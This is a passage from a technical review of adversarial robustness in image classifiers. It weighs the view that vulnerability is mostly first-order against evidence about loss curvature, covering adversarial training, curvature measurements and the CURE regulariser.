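where $S$ is a layer's greatest slope and $K$ its greatest rate of change of slope. For one six-layer network, their certificates covered 47.16% of test images at a radius of 36/255. PGD left 48.46% correctly classified, so the guarantee was within 1.3 points of what an actual attack could do.

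But that network is otherwise weak. Its clean accuracy was 56%, and the best of their CIFAR-10 models reached 62%, compared with 93.6% for the most robust model in Bunzel's survey. The highest certified accuracy that Entesari and colleagues report at a radius of 108/255, still below the usual $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5, is 31.6%.

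## The argument that adversarial vulnerability is mostly first-order

A bound on curvature allows a large remainder but does not show that real networks have one. The opposite view, that the gradient accounts for most of the vulnerability, is older and is supported by good evidence.

### Networks that behave too linearly

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they behave too linearly. Earlier speculation had blamed extreme nonlinearity, which might create small pockets of error near every image. In a linear model with $n$ inputs, an FGSM step of radius $\varepsilon$ changes the score by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average absolute weight, so for fixed $\varepsilon$ and $m$ the change grows with the number of inputs. Their logistic regression for telling handwritten 3s from 7s misclassified 1.6% of clean images and 99% of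 images after an FGSM step of a quarter of the pixel range.

The second premise is that deep networks are close to linear by design. ReLU units are linear on either side of zero, which makes them easy to train, and engineers tune sigmoid networks to operate mostly in the nearly linear middle of the curve. An attack that is exact for linear models should therefore hurt deep ones too. On MNIST, the same FGSM step raised the error of a maxout network (whose units output the largest of several linear functions) to 89.4%. Goodfellow and colleagues also traced the logits of one image along the FGSM direction and found visibly piecewise linear curves. The image stayed misclassified over a wide range of step sizes, which suggests that its adversarial examples are not confined to a small pocket.

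The linear view also helps explain why an adversarial example made for one model often fools another. If networks trained on the same task resemble the same linear classifier, they should make the same mistakes. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked the maxout network and tested the resulting images on two shallow models. When the maxout network and a linear softmax classifier both misclassified an image, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. For the maxout network and an RBF network, whose units respond only near a stored point, the figure was 54.3%.

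*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) called the linear explanation "currently generally accepted". But the success of FGSM shows only that the gradient direction remains harmful over the distance of the step, not that the loss rises by the amount the gradient predicts. A step of a quarter of the pixel range, about 64 levels out of 255, can succeed even if the slope changes a good deal along the way.

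### How the gradient grows with the size of the image

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues kept the linear explanation but corrected its growth rate. The sum $\varepsilon m n$ is proportional to $n$ only if the average weight magnitude $m$ stays fixed as $n$ grows, but in practice $m$ shrinks. Standard initialisation gives the weights into a unit with $n$ inputs a variance proportional to $1/n$, so that signals keep roughly the same size from layer to layer. A typical weight's magnitude is then proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, so the sum grows in proportion to $\sqrt n$.

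The same holds for deep ReLU networks at initialisation. The derivative of a logit $z_k$ with respect to one pixel value $x_i$ is a sum over all paths through the network from that pixel value to the logit. A path contributes the product of its weights if every ReLU on it is on, and nothing otherwise. Now take the average square of this sum. The weights are independent with mean zero, so products of two different paths average to zero. Each weight has variance 2 divided by the number of inputs to its unit, and each ReLU is on half the time, so every layer contributes a factor of one over its number of inputs. With $d$ pixel values and hidden layers of widths $n_1,\dots,n_L$, this gives

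$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x_i}\Big)^2\Big]\;\approx\;\underbrace{n_1\cdots n_L}_{\text{number of paths}}\times\frac{1}{d\,n_1\cdots n_L}=\frac1d .$$

The layer widths cancel, so each entry of the gradient has size about $1/\sqrt d$. The gradient's $\ell_2$ norm therefore does not depend on the image size, while its $\ell_1$ norm, which matters for $\ell_\infty$ attacks, grows like $\sqrt d$. The same scaling holds for convolutional networks, up to effects at the image border. Average pooling weakens this scaling because its fixed weights are smaller than random ones. The theorems do not cover residual connections.

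Training destroys the independence that the proof needs, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested the law on trained networks. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, which adds no information but multiplies $d$ by up to 64. The $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient on test images still grew like $\sqrt d$, and vulnerability grew with it, while accuracy stayed the same. Strong adversarial training with PGD removed the dependence on $d$. But on the training images, the gradient norm fell over most of training and stopped depending on image size, even without regularisation. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that away from the training points, networks tend to return to the large gradients they had at initialisation. This could limit the effect of a gradient penalty, which acts only on training images.

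### Four observations at a small radius

Large gradients could still be only part of the story. To find out how large a part, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained many copies of a small CIFAR-10 network with six convolutional layers, varying the method and its strength. The methods included $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ gradient penalties, training on a mix of clean images and one-step attacks, and training on seven-step PGD attacks. They then attacked every network with PGD at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.5% of the pixel range. They give four reasons for thinking that the vulnerability is largely first-order:

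- Gradient penalties, which use only first-order information, protected the networks against iterative attacks.
- Training on PGD attacks gave nearly the same results as training on one-step attacks.
- A network's vulnerability was almost a function of its average gradient norm, whichever method had produced that norm.
- A gradient penalty of weight $\varepsilon/2$ closely matched one-step adversarial training at radius $\varepsilon$, as the first-order expansion predicts, over the whole range of strengths.

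Comparing PGD training with a gradient penalty is a good test of whether higher-order terms matter, because the penalty uses only the gradient at the centre of the ball. If the loss curved much inside the ball, PGD training should have given better robustness at the same accuracy, but it did not. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues acknowledge that higher-order terms may dominate for a finite perturbation, but conclude from these results that in practice they don't.

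### The same argument at 8/255

A radius of 0.5% is 1.3 levels out of 255, about a sixth of the usual 8 levels. The experiments on image size used a radius of 0.08%, or a fifth of one level, too small a change for an 8-bit image file to store.

Under the quadratic model, curvature that adds 10% to the linear rise at a perturbation size of 0.5% adds 63% at 8/255. Only the larger addition would be easy to see in a plot of trained networks, so the agreement at 0.5% doesn't rule out a large remainder at 8/255. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attacked was far less accurate under PGD than under FGSM at 4/255, so it already had a large remainder at that size.

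At any radius, the close relation between gradient norm and vulnerability is weaker evidence than it seems that vulnerability is mostly first-order. The same relation would appear if curvature rose and fell with the gradient, as it does in logistic regression when the prediction's confidence changes. The gradient norm would then correctly rank the networks by vulnerability even if the first-order estimate were several times too small for all of them.

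The paper's own data contain a hint of this. For the networks trained on the largest images, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues divided the rise in loss under attack by the radius, which gives the average slope between the image and its perturbed version. The gradient norm at the image was about half that slope, so the first-order estimate accounted for about half of the rise at a radius of 0.08%. (These images have 64 times as many pixel values as the originals, so by the $\sqrt d$ law the attack is comparable to one at 0.64% on images of the original size.) They suggest that this gap may be why iterative adversarial training works better in practice than single-step training.

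I would keep the part of the conclusion about ordinary networks. Their gradients are large enough for changes of one or two pixel levels to cause errors, and reducing those gradients helps. But it does not follow that, once a defence has reduced the gradient, the gradient still determines the loss at 8/255.

### One gradient step on a random network

Theorists have since proved a version of the linear explanation for networks with random weights. For a linear function $f(x)=w\cdot x$, the shortest perturbation that flips the sign of the output has length $|w\cdot x|/\|w\|$. As *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) notes, this is small whenever $|w\cdot x|$ is much smaller than $\|w\|$. In high dimension a random $w$ is nearly orthogonal to any given $x$, with $|w\cdot x|$ around $\|w\|\|x\|/\sqrt d$, so the flipping distance is about

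$$\frac{\|x\|}{\sqrt d},$$

which is the root-mean-square pixel value. If that value is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, a Euclidean distance of about 0.5 is enough. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker on a CIFAR-10 image needs about 3/255.

A nonlinear network behaves in the same way if its gradient barely changes over the flipping distance. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, write the condition as

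$$\|\nabla f(x+v)-\nabla f(x)\|\ll\|\nabla f(x)\|\quad\text{for all }\|v\|\lesssim\frac{|f(x)|}{\|\nabla f(x)\|}.$$

The output then falls at a nearly constant rate along the gradient direction, and a single step of the right length takes it through zero.

Daniely and Schacham (2020) gave the first result of this type in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*. They proved that the gradient of a random ReLU network with rapidly narrowing layers stays large throughout a ball around the input, so an attacker who follows it in many small steps soon flips the output. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) showed in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* that one step is enough for random two-layer networks. With inputs scaled to norm $\sqrt d$ and a smooth activation, the output and the gradient norm are both of order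 1, while the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is of order $1/\sqrt d$, up to logarithms. The flipping distance is therefore of order 1, and the gradient changes by only about $1/\sqrt d$ over that distance. The crossover radius is of order $\sqrt d$, which is much larger than the flipping distance.

ReLU networks have no useful Hessian, so Bubeck and colleagues instead count the units that switch on or off. A move of length $R$ switches only a fraction of about $R/\sqrt d$ of the units, up to logarithmic factors. The contributions of the switched units have random signs and largely cancel, so the network can have many kinks and still be nearly linear over the length of an adversarial perturbation.

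Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed the upper limits on width that the earlier proofs needed. They prove near-linearity only along the gradient direction, which is enough for an attack but not for a bound on the worst-case loss.

These theorems require impractically wide networks. The proof outline of Bartlett and colleagues assumes that the narrowest of $\ell$ hidden layers has at least $(C\ell\log d_{\max})^{240\ell}$ units, where $d_{\max}$ is the largest layer or input size. With $C=1$, one hidden layer and $d_{\max}=3{,}072$, that is about $10^{217}$ units. The effect appears at much smaller widths in simulations by Bubeck and colleagues, where the step needed to flip a two-layer network's output stayed roughly constant as the dimension and the width grew. They saw the same with up to six hidden layers. Bartlett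 and colleagues also prove that the effect can disappear at great depth, because random ReLU networks whose depth grows polynomially with $d$ can compute a nearly constant function, which has no adversarial examples.

### Trained networks that stay close to their starting point

*Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Mianjy and colleagues, 2022) extends the result from random networks to two-layer ReLU networks whose weights have moved only slightly in training. In a network with $m$ hidden units, each unit's weight vector may lie at most $C_0/\sqrt m$ from its random starting value, for some constant $C_0$. Theorists like this "lazy" regime because they can prove that training succeeds in it and that the network generalises.

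The theorem covers all networks in this region at once, so the training method doesn't matter. Adversarial training cannot help unless it moves the weights out of the region. For any data on the unit sphere, an attacker with a radius of order $1/\sqrt d$, up to logarithmic factors, succeeds on at least 90% of inputs.

Wang and colleagues checked this on MNIST zeros and ones, shrinking the images to vary $d$ and scaling each to norm 1. They trained with PGD attacks and, after every update, projected the weights back into the allowed region. Robust accuracy fell to zero at attack radii just above $5/\sqrt d$, which is 0.18 for full-size images. Then they fixed the attack radius at 0.2 and let the weights move farther. Once the limit on their movement was slightly above $25/\sqrt m$, adversarial training produced networks that resisted PGD completely.

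All five results give a flipping distance of about $\|x\|/\sqrt d$, up to slowly growing factors, under these assumptions:

| Result | Network | Width | Attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Daniely and Schacham | Random ReLU, fixed depth | Each layer far narrower than the one before | Many small steps |
| Bubeck and colleagues | Random, two layers | Less than exponential in $d$; for ReLU also at least about $d\log^2 d$ | One step |
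| Bartlett and colleagues | Random ReLU, fixed depth | Widths polynomial in one another suffice | One step |
| Montanari and Wu | Random, two or more layers | No upper limit | One step |
| Wang and colleagues | Two-layer ReLU near initialisation | Between about $d^{2.4}$ and $\exp(d^{0.24})$ | One step |

### Where the theory stops

Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether ordinary trained networks are nearly linear, as random ones are. Daniely and Schacham offer a little evidence that the distances to adversarial examples, at least, stay similar after training. They trained networks of two to eight layers to tell even from odd MNIST digits, scaled the images to norm 28, and found adversarial examples for most images within a few units. The theory for random weights predicts a distance of order 1.

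Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, are more sceptical of the linear explanation. Their algorithm takes a line through the input space and computes exactly where a ReLU network switches from one linear piece to the next. In trained networks, lines in the FGSM direction crossed more pieces than lines in random directions, and they conclude that a core assumption of the linear explanation is false. They also found much less nonlinearity in networks trained with DiffAI, a method for provable robustness. But counting pieces doesn't settle the question, because the count ignores how much the slope changes at each kink. The proof for random ReLU networks allows many kinks, as long as their effects cancel.

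A more serious difficulty concerns the radius. All these theorems are about the distance at which an *undefended* network fails, and the purpose of a defence is to make that distance longer. Let $c$ be the change in output that the attacker needs, $\|g\|$ the gradient norm and $\nu$ the curvature. The flipping distance in the linear model is $c/\|g\|$. Over that distance the gradient changes by about $\nu c/\|g\|$, which as a fraction of its own norm is

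$$\frac{\nu c}{\|g\|^2}.$$

If a defence cuts the gradient tenfold and leaves the curvature unchanged, this fraction grows a hundredfold, because the linear model has to hold over ten times the distance and the gradient is ten times smaller. In a random network with $d=3{,}072$, the fraction is about $1/\sqrt d\approx0.02$, ignoring constants and logarithms. After a tenfold cut it would be about 2, so curvature that was negligible before the defence would change the gradient by twice the gradient's norm before the attacker reached the boundary.

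### Too linear and too curved

The two explanations therefore apply to different stages. The loss can rise no faster than the steepest gradient in the ball allows, and that gradient is at most the gradient at the centre plus the largest change from it:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)\;\le\;\varepsilon\,\|g\|_*+\varepsilon\max_{\|v\|\le\varepsilon}\|\nabla\ell(x+v)-g\|_* .$$

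In an ordinary network, the first term on the right is already large at a radius of one or two levels. "Too linear" is a fair description, since the slope is steep and stays steep long enough for one step to do the damage. After a defence has made the gradient at the image small, the second term decides the outcome, and the network fails if it is too curved. To keep the whole bound low, training has to make the gradient small at the image and keep it small across the ball. (This is sufficient but not strictly necessary, because a steep slope that leads downhill does no harm.)

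Goodfellow and colleagues also held that resisting attacks takes more nonlinearity. This is compatible with the advice to reduce curvature, because the network can bend outside the perturbation balls around the training images. A linear classifier has the same slope everywhere, so it cannot be flat around the images and still give different outputs for different classes. A network with a hidden layer can be flat around each image and curve in the space between them to change its output.

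Training may not find such a function, even though one exists. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained their maxout network on FGSM examples, its error under FGSM fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Bubeck and colleagues point out that networks trained this way still fail against multi-step attacks, and that explaining this failure theoretically remains a challenge. Their own theorems cannot explain it because they apply only where the gradient hardly changes.

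## How adversarial training flattens the loss surface

If robustness requires a gradient that stays small across the whole ball, networks that resist PGD should be less curved than ordinary ones. Several groups have tested this, and their results depend a good deal on how they measure curvature.

### Curvature over a finite distance

The input Hessian of a CIFAR-10 network has 9.4 million entries, and for a 224-by-224 ImageNet picture it has more than 22 billion. Eigenvalue algorithms don't need the whole table, though. They only need to multiply $H$ by vectors, and the product $Hz$ is the rate at which the gradient changes as the image moves in the direction $z$:

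$$Hz\approx\frac{\nabla\ell(x+hz)-\nabla\ell(x)}{h}.$$

This takes two gradient computations, and it becomes exact as $h$ shrinks to zero. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues keep $h$ finite to capture the kinks near the image. (At finite $h$ the products no longer come from one exact matrix, so the resulting eigenvalues are summaries of how the gradient changes over a distance $h$.)

A finite difference can detect curvature that the pointwise second derivative misses. Suppose we replace the parabola $\tfrac12\nu s^2$ with a chain of straight pieces that join every 0.001. The chain's second derivative is zero everywhere except at the joints, where the slope jumps by $0.001\nu$. Over a distance of 0.1, though, the chain and the parabola are practically the same curve, and a finite difference with $h=0.1$ gives a curvature of $\nu$.

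The logits of a ReLU network are piecewise linear in the 3,072 input dimensions, so at almost every image the exact Hessian of the cross-entropy loss is $J^\top(\nabla_z^2L)J$. The middle factor is $\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top$, where $p$ is the vector of class probabilities. This matrix has no negative eigenvalues, and with ten classes its rank is at most nine. At these images, the exact Hessian of any ReLU network on CIFAR-10 therefore has at most nine nonzero eigenvalues out of 3,072, all positive, and they don't reflect how the slope of the logits changes from one linear piece to the next.

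The pieces are also small. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) reports that, throughout training, the distance from an input to the nearest boundary between pieces stays comparable to one divided by the number of neurons. In a large network, the exact Hessian therefore describes the loss only in a tiny region around the image.

A smooth activation function removes the kinks. Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, measure curvature on networks with the softplus activation $\log(1+e^{\beta z})/\beta$ at $\beta=1{,}000$. This function is almost indistinguishable from ReLU but has a second derivative everywhere. That derivative peaks at 250 and is large only within a few thousandths of $z=0$, so the measurement is still very local.

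The measured curvature can depend heavily on $h$. Suppose the slope jumps by 1 at a distance of 0.01 from the image and is constant otherwise. The measured curvature is then 0 for any $h$ below 0.01, 50 at $h=0.02$ and 10 at $h=0.1$. Curvature figures from different papers are comparable only if the papers used similar values of $h$.

### Relative and absolute measures

Srinivas and colleagues proposed the normalised curvature, which divides the Hessian norm by the gradient norm, because the Hessian norm alone depends on the scale of the loss as well as its nonlinearity. Doubling the loss doubles both the gradient and the Hessian without making the function any less linear, and the division cancels this scaling. Robust networks have small gradients, so one would expect their Hessians to be small too, even if they were no closer to linear than other networks.

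A different measure does without derivatives of second order altogether. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, define the *local linearity measure* as the largest error of the first-order approximation anywhere in the ball:

$$\gamma(\varepsilon,x)=\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\big|\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)-g\cdot\delta\big| .$$

Finding this maximum is as hard as finding the worst-case loss, so they also search for it with PGD, using 50 steps to maximize the error instead of the loss. The value they report is therefore a lower bound on $\gamma$. Because the search covers the whole ball, it can detect kinks that a finite difference with a short $h$ would miss.

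The remainder $R(\varepsilon)$ always lies between $-\gamma$ and $\gamma$. This is because the loss is at least $\ell(x)+\varepsilon\|g\|_*-\gamma$ after the best step for the linear model, which for the $\ell_\infty$ norm is FGSM, and at most $\ell(x)+\varepsilon\|g\|_*+\gamma$ everywhere in the ball. A small remainder does not guarantee a small $\gamma$, however, because $\gamma$ also counts errors that are harmless to a defender, such as a loss that falls where the linear model predicts no change.

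For cross-entropy, a small $\gamma$ also limits the first-order term, because cross-entropy curves whenever the logits change, so the loss can't be both steep and linear across the ball. Qin and colleagues show that, up to the error of a quadratic approximation, $|g\cdot\delta|$ is at most $\sqrt{2\gamma/p_y}$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class. With $p_y=0.9$ and $\gamma=0.1$, the bound is about 0.47.

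The ELLE method of Rocamora and colleagues estimates linearity with less computation, using only loss values. As *SORA* (2026) describes it, ELLE draws two random points in the box around the image and a third on the line between them, then compares the loss at the third point with a straight-line interpolation between the losses at the other two. This takes three forward passes. But random points seldom differ along an adversarial direction, so a small ELLE error is weaker evidence of linearity than a small $\gamma$.

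### Before and after adversarial fine-tuning

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues started with ResNet-18 networks trained normally on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They then fine-tuned the networks on adversarial examples, for 20 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 10 on SVHN. Starting from trained networks let them separate the effect of the adversarial examples from the other effects of training from scratch. They made the examples with DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly linearises the classifier and steps to the nearest class boundary of the linearised version.

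The curvature profile is the sorted list of eigenvalues of the finite-difference Hessian, averaged over 100 random test images. Only a few of the 3,072 eigenvalues were large, so the loss curves sharply in a few directions and hardly at all in the rest. Adversarial fine-tuning greatly reduced the large eigenvalues on both datasets. In cross-sections of the input space, the decision boundaries also became flatter and moved farther from the images.

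The curvature that remained lay mostly along the gradient, whose alignment with the top eigenvector rose from 0.43 to 0.90.

They also attacked the CIFAR-10 network before and after fine-tuning, at a radius of 4/255:

| Attack | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| DeepFool ($\ell_\infty$ version) | 11.0% | 57.5% |
| PGD-7 | 0.5% | 57.2% |
| PGD-20 | 0.2% | 56.9% |

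Nineteen extra gradient steps lower the original network's accuracy by almost 38 points and the fine-tuned network's by about 4. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call this somewhat paradoxical. The fine-tuned network is more robust, but also easier to fool in the sense that a simple attack works almost as well as an elaborate one.

### What the gap between weak and strong attacks measures

The bounds on the loss in terms of $\gamma$ resolve the paradox. If no point in the ball has a loss above $\ell(x)+\varepsilon\|g\|_*+\gamma$ and FGSM reaches at least $\ell(x)+\varepsilon\|g\|_*-\gamma$, no attack can beat FGSM by more than $2\gamma$. When the loss is nearly linear, $\gamma$ is small, so extra attack steps can add little. *Batch-in-Batch* (2024) therefore compares the success rates of a one-step attack and PGD-10 throughout training to judge how linear each network's loss is.

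A small gap between FGSM and PGD suggests that the loss is nearly linear, but does not prove it. In the quadratic model with an $\ell_2$ ball, suppose that the gradient points exactly along the top eigenvector. The worst perturbation is then $\varepsilon g/\|g\|$, whatever the size of the curvature, so a single step finds it even though the loss rises by $\tfrac12\varepsilon^2\nu$ more than the gradient predicts. One-step attacks succeed as long as the direction of the gradient stays the same across the ball, even if its length grows. The alignment in the fine-tuned network was 0.90, so this may explain some of the agreement between FGSM and PGD. The eigenvalue profiles are therefore better evidence that the loss itself became flatter.

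The agreement is also weaker at larger radii. For the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, the gap between FGSM and PGD-20 at 8/255 was 10 points. The networks differ, so the comparison is loose, but one would expect a wider gap if some curvature remains, because doubling the radius doubles the linear term and quadruples the quadratic one. Qin and colleagues found that the accuracy of their adversarially trained Wide-ResNet-28-8 fell from 54.0% under an attack that always pushes towards the strongest wrong class to 48.8% under one that targets each wrong class in turn. They suspect that some gradient masking survives even in standard adversarial training.

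### The number of attack steps in training

How much the loss flattens depends on the attack that supplies the training examples. Qin and colleagues trained a Wide-ResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 five times, changing only the number of PGD steps, and tracked $\gamma$ on the training images. They then measured robust accuracy with the attack that aims at every wrong class:

| PGD steps in training | Order of magnitude of $\gamma$ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
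| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 84.42% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 10 | 83.67% | 0.0% |
| 4 | 0.1 | 87.70% | 45.91% |
| 8 | 0.1 | 87.20% | 46.03% |
| 16 | 0.1 | 86.78% | 46.14% |

A cross-entropy of 10 means that the network gives the correct class a probability of about 0.00005. An error of 10 makes the first-order estimate useless, because the network can misclassify an image once the loss reaches 0.69. An error of 0.1 is tolerable for most purposes. Between two and four steps, $\gamma$ falls about a hundredfold and robust accuracy rises from zero to 46%. Going from four steps to sixteen raises robust accuracy by only a quarter of a percentage point.

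All five networks trained on perturbed images at the same radius, and the two failures even have lower clean accuracy than the successes. The two failed because an attack with one or two steps relies on gradients near its starting point. Training can make such an attack ineffective by curving the loss surface so that those gradients no longer lead to adversarial examples, which is easier than removing the examples. Single-step training can cause this quite suddenly. In plots around one test image of a deer, the loss surface was jagged after training with one attack step and smooth after training with eight.

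Measuring on training images could have made the loss surface look flatter than it is on test images. Srinivas and colleagues found that gradient and Hessian norms were more than ten times larger on test images than on training images, even for ordinary networks. But when Qin and colleagues computed $\gamma$ on the CIFAR-10 test set, two-step adversarial training still gave much larger values than 20-step training. Srinivas and colleagues also found that the normalised curvature was nearly the same on training and test images, but they don't explain why. Confidence is a plausible reason, because in logistic regression its effects on the gradient and the Hessian cancel in their ratio.

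### Other networks and longer distances

Srinivas and colleagues repeated the before-and-after comparison with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, which has the same image size as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes. Their adversarial training was mild, with three PGD steps and an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.1, and it cost only half a point of clean accuracy. These are averages over the test images:

| Quantity | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Reduction |
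| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient norm | 19.7 | 8.0 | 2.5-fold |
| Hessian norm | 6,062 | 501 | 12-fold |
| Normalised curvature | 271 | 64 | 4-fold |

Much of the fall in the Hessian norm under adversarial training reflects the smaller gradient, but a fourfold reduction remains after correcting for gradient size. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that robust training lowered the normalised curvature of ImageNet models by more than three orders of magnitude.

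Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, measured how far from an image the linear approximation holds, which these pointwise figures don't show. They moved each image in random and adversarial directions and compared the features in the last hidden layer of a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network with the prediction from the Jacobian at the original image. The error grew quickly in the ordinary network. After adversarial training, the features stayed close to the linear prediction out to about the training radius, even in the adversarial direction. The largest singular value of the Jacobian, which is the greatest first-order sensitivity in any direction, also stayed low near the image, whereas it became large in the ordinary network.

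Roth and colleagues then gauged the size of the network's linear pieces by counting how many ReLU units kept their on-or-off state when noise moved the input. Adversarial training made the pieces around test images much larger. It did not change the pieces around inputs drawn at random from the whole input space, so the network can still bend between the images.

They also prove that once the loss is flat, adversarial training can reduce to a first-order penalty. If the whole ball lies within one linear piece, and the attack maximises the distance between the clean and the perturbed logits, then in the limit of large attack steps adversarial training is equivalent to penalising the largest first-order change in the logits that a perturbation can cause. This penalty is on the whole Jacobian rather than on the gradient of the loss.

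The most recent measurements are less favourable. Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026), in *How Local Is Local Enough?*, studied ImageNet networks and asked at what distance the features depart from the linear prediction by more than 10%, in length or in direction, averaged over random directions. They give distances in gray levels, where one level is a root-mean-square change of 1/255 per pixel value. For seven encoders without adversarial training, the median distance was between 0.05 and 0.31 levels, mostly less than the error from rounding an image to 8 bits. Adversarial training at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 4/255 lengthened it, but not by much:

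| Network | Ordinary training | Adversarial training at 4/255 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 0.23 levels | 0.38 levels |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.13 levels | 0.42 levels |
| ViT-S/16 | 0.23 levels | 0.77 levels |

A ResNet-50 trained at 8/255 departed from the linear prediction after only 0.09 levels. With $\ell_2$ training, the distance stayed between 0.20 and 0.23 levels for every radius up to 5 (3.3 levels), while the mean squared length of the linear prediction fell by a factor of about 1,700.

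This looks like a contradiction of Roth and colleagues, but much of it comes from dividing by different things. A 1,700-fold fall in squared length is a 41-fold fall in length. Suppose that training shrinks the linear and the nonlinear part of the response by 41 times each. The absolute error, which Roth and colleagues plot, then falls 41-fold and the network looks flat. The relative error is the same as before at every distance, so the 10% departure comes just as early. (The networks and datasets differ too, and a deviation in the features need not carry over to the loss.)

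The absolute error matters to a defender because it adds to the worst-case loss, and adversarial training does reduce it. The relative error matters more for predicting the worst-case loss from the gradient at the image. The results of Szymkowiak and colleagues suggest that robust training helps far less with relative error than the flat surfaces in the earlier papers imply. I would be cautious about this conclusion, since they averaged over random directions, and FGSM and PGD agree closely on robust networks, which shows that the gradient remains a good guide to the adversarial direction.

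This flattening is in the loss as a function of the input. *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?* (2024) found that the top eigenvalues of the Hessian with respect to the weights were much larger after adversarial training than after ordinary training, which is consistent with the sharpening that Yamada and colleagues describe.

### Cause, effect or by-product

Flat loss surfaces and robustness appear together in these experiments, but that does not establish that one causes the other. The quadratic model gives a good reason to think flatness helps cause robustness, because lowering the curvature in that model while keeping the gradient fixed moves the nearest adversarial example farther away.

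Conversely, any method that achieves a low worst-case loss and a small gradient will produce a small $\gamma$, whatever its mechanism. Cross-entropy is never negative, so if the worst-case loss in a ball is $B$, the loss anywhere in the ball differs from the loss at its center by at most $B$. Therefore $\gamma\le B+\varepsilon\|g\|_*$.

The loss surface can flatten with no gain in robustness. For the linear classifier with a margin of 5 and an attack strength of 5, dividing the weights and bias by four doesn't change which perturbations fool it. But $\gamma$ falls from 0.65 to 0.16, and the normalised curvature falls about fivefold, more than in the CIFAR-100 experiment of Srinivas and colleagues. A network that only became less confident would show the same pattern. Lower confidence can't explain how the networks of Qin and colleagues went from 0% to 46% robust accuracy, but it does mean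 that a modest fall in either measure is weak evidence of robustness by itself.

Reducing the gradient may also flatten the loss surface somewhat. When Srinivas and colleagues penalised only the gradient norm, the normalised curvature fell from 271 to 89. They conjecture that this is partly because the cross-entropy part of the Hessian, $J^\top(\nabla_z^2L)J$, shrinks along with the Jacobian.

Two recent papers caution against inferring robustness from the geometry of the loss surface. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) compares two adversarially trained models whose average loss rose along almost the same smooth curve during a PGD-20 attack. Their final average losses differed by only 0.052, but their robust accuracies were not correspondingly close. Average loss can hide a difference in accuracy because accuracy depends on how many images cross the decision boundary, not on the mean loss.

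ReLU networks trained without adversarial examples can also look more robust than they are. Humayun and colleagues reported in 2024 that such networks, if trained far beyond the point of fitting their data, end up with fewer boundaries between linear pieces near the training images and begin to resist PGD. In *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking*, van den Beemt, van Laarhoven and Loog (2026) reproduced the effect, but when they used stronger attacks on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.06, almost none of the apparent robustness remained. They attribute the false appearance of robustness to numerical faults late in training that spoil the gradients PGD depends on. Their small MNIST networks did keep some robustness, but having few boundaries near the training images clearly does not guarantee it.

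Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ask whether the lower curvature causes robustness or is a by-product of something more complicated that adversarial training does. Answering this requires lowering the curvature directly, without training on adversarial examples, and testing whether the network then withstands a strong attack, because measuring more adversarially trained networks would not distinguish the two explanations.

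## Does penalising curvature produce robustness?

A clean test of whether lower curvature causes robustness would reduce the curvature, keep the size of the gradient fixed, and then attack the network with something stronger than PGD. Most of the methods below were built as defences, and most of them change the gradient as well as the curvature. We can therefore attribute a gain in robustness to curvature only after accounting for what else the method changed.

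### Penalising the change in the gradient

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues answered their own question with a training penalty called CURE, for curvature regularisation. It starts from the sum of the squared eigenvalues of the input Hessian, which is large if the loss curves strongly in any direction. This sum equals the squared Frobenius norm of $H$ (the sum of the squares of all its entries), and one can estimate it without ever computing $H$. Let $z$ be a random vector with independent standard normal entries. The average of $z_iz_j$ is 1 if $i=j$ and 0 otherwise, so

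$$\mathbb{E}\,\|Hz\|^2=\mathbb{E}\,[z^\top H^2z]=\mathrm{trace}(H^2)=\sum_i\lambda_i^2 .$$

Replacing $Hz$ with a finite difference of gradients gives

$$\sum_i\lambda_i^2\;\approx\;\frac1{h^2}\,\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\nabla\ell(x+hz)-\nabla\ell(x)\big\|^2 .$$

Every random direction costs another backward pass. Since only a few of the 3,072 eigenvalues are large, a random direction is also nearly orthogonal to the ones that matter. CURE therefore uses a single direction that is likely to be strongly curved, the sign of the gradient scaled to unit length:

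$$z=\frac{\mathrm{sign}(g)}{\|\mathrm{sign}(g)\|_2},\qquad \text{objective: }\ \ell(x)+\alpha\,\big\|\nabla\ell(x+hz)-\nabla\ell(x)\big\|^2 .$$

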